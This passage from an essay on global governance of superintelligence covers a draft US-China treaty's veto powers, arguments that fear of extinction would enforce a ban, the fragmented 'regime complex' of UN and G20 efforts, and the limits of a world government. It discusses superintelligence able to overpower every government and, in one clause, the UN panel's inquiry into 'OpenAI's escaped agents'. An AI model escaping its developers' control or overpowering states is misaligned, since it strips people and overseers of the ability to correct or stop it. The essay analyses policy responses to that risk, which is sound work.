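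| Whether to admit a surprise inspection | Must do so within 24 hours | Each can veto an inspection of itself |
| Whether someone has broken the agreement | Has no vote | Each can block a finding against itself |
| How to amend the agreement | May make suggestions, but the result binds it | Both must agree |
| Whether to leave | May leave without its chips | The same in law, but nobody could safely take their chips |

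Overall, the draft treaty sets up joint rule by the United States and China. For those two countries, it is still mostly an agreement between sovereign states. For an ordinary member, it comes very close to a world government for a single subject, because the member can withdraw only by giving up the technology it would want to keep.

The veto does the most harm between the powers that most suspect each other. If American spies thought they had found a secret Chinese data centre, China could block the inspection. Each power would therefore keep its own intelligence operation and could take protective action without the Council's consent. Between the two strongest members, enforcement would rest on the threat of sabotage or attack, as it does under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. With the treaty, they would be less likely to need that threat, because routine inspections at declared sites would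 settle many suspicions early.

### Self-interest as the enforcer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a ban would need less coercion than this suggests, because leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them would want to help enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A leader who weighs each outcome by its probability would find building superintelligence worthwhile if they considered extinction less than 19 times as bad as winning is good. If the odds were reversed, winning would have to be more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the real odds are even worse.

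The argument relies on fear of other states to restrain a leader who still disagreed. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all treated an AI project as a threat to their survival, few governments would dare to continue it.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes a similar case from national security. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower every government's security forces, including those of the country that built it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate an agreement that members would defend with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He admits there is little support for this in Washington, but calls for a ban have come from people as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a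 former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

These arguments depend on leaders believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and many do not. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that states disagree radically about how important AI will be, so they also differ in how much they would give up to control it. There are some signs of agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that senior Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang, have called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. But officials can support such measures without expecting superintelligence to kill everyone.

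Even leaders who believed that superintelligence could cause extinction might cheat. The draft agreement forbids training far below the level at which anyone expects a superintelligence, because nobody knows where the danger starts. A government could therefore train at ten times the limit to get better cyberweapons or a richer economy, while sincerely believing that it was still well short of the danger. Its rival might then do the same. Fear of extinction is a reason to stop before building a superintelligence, but it is a weaker reason to obey the cautious limit that inspectors would have to enforce.

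Treaties can also take too long. The first treaty to reduce the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons, signed in 1991, followed nine years of intermittent talks. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 5 × 10^21 nine years from now, too little to require permission under the draft. Frightened governments can move faster. In 1963, after years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They agreed so quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

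### Many partial institutions

By early 2024, less than a year after Altman and his colleagues proposed their agency, the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In a paper, Carnegie instead predicted a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller clubs of large economies.

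The paper gave AI institutions four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. One body would struggle to do all four, and the tasks suit different groups of countries. Almost every state could join a scientific panel, while a few countries with the relevant technology might agree on security rules more quickly. Governments also don't have to wait for a treaty, since they can begin with voluntary rules and make some of them binding later.

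The paper acknowledged that overlapping bodies leave gaps, and that a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up its own. It cited cyberspace as a warning, since quarrels between the major powers had left the rules there badly fragmented. These faults are tolerable for technical standards, where a country that goes its own way mainly inconveniences others. They are much more serious for a ban on superintelligence, which would fail if one capable country found a gap.

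### How far diplomacy has come

The 2024 prediction has held up well so far. At the first AI summit, in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and many others signed a declaration on the risks of AI. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title, and Chesterman thought the event sometimes resembled a trade fair.

One of the UN's two permanent bodies for AI is the scientific panel that later investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. It first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* suggests that the panel could give governments shared evidence for their policies, if it can balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. In its preliminary report that July, summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned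 that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel can advise governments but has no power to inspect laboratories.

Governments discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Nearly 170 states attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found that they disagreed about human rights and offered very little on keeping AI from threatening peace and security. Their most promising common subject was access to the technology. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its chairs must also lead talks on "common understandings" about priorities, although states still differ over what form the institutions should take.

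Britain wants to move faster through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
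- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement includes no limit on compute and no penalty for a country that ignores the Compact. G20 agreements are normally political promises without legal force. The more immediate difficulty is that Britain needs the United States and China on board, as Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI*.

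A few texts have legal force. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that binds the states that ratify it. But the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt their national security work. States have not agreed on any binding limit to how powerful an AI system may be.

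Scher and colleagues sketch a possible route to their agreement. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is part of the second stage, but the two governments have not yet issued the declaration or begun exchanging the information.

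*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. It therefore recommends preparing for one, with diplomatic back-channels and better ways for companies to share information with governments. This is sensible for a crisis that people can survive and learn from, such as a large cyberattack, but it would not help if the first serious crisis were a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

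### Where a world government would add something

Unlike a world government, current diplomacy has no law that binds states without their consent, no courts that can reach the people responsible, and no force stronger than any member state. The draft agreement would provide some of this for most countries, but not for the two strongest. How much this gap matters depends on the danger.

The choice between a world government and agreements among states matters little for controlling a careless company, because the company's own government can license it, inspect it and shut it down. An agreement on common standards would weaken the excuse that foreign rivals are less careful. The obstacle is a government that does not want to act, and such a government would probably also refuse to join a world authority.

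Criminals and terrorists who misuse AI are harder to deal with, because they can work from a country with weak police. States can still agree to outlaw the misuse and help one another investigate, as they do for chemical weapons. A world government could search buildings in a country that refused to help, but searches would help little once people had downloaded a dangerous model.

Pressure from the United States and China would probably be enough to stop a smaller state's forbidden AI project. The lack of a world government would matter only if one of the two protected that state, as Russia protected Syria.

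Rival states can agree to rule out particular military uses of AI, and in 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But limits on large training runs would not cover many specialised weapons, and no agreement removes the fear that makes states want them. A world government would remove that fear only if its members disarmed.

The gap in enforcement matters most if the United States or China decides to build superintelligence itself. An agreement could expose the project and give the other country time to respond, but it could not safely compel a nuclear-armed violator to stop. A world government could not safely do so either, unless its members had already disarmed.

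The two powers might also betray the other members together. Under the draft, they could amend the agreement to allow a joint superintelligence project. The other members would have no vote on the change and no court to appeal to, though they could object at the review conference that the Council must hold every three years.
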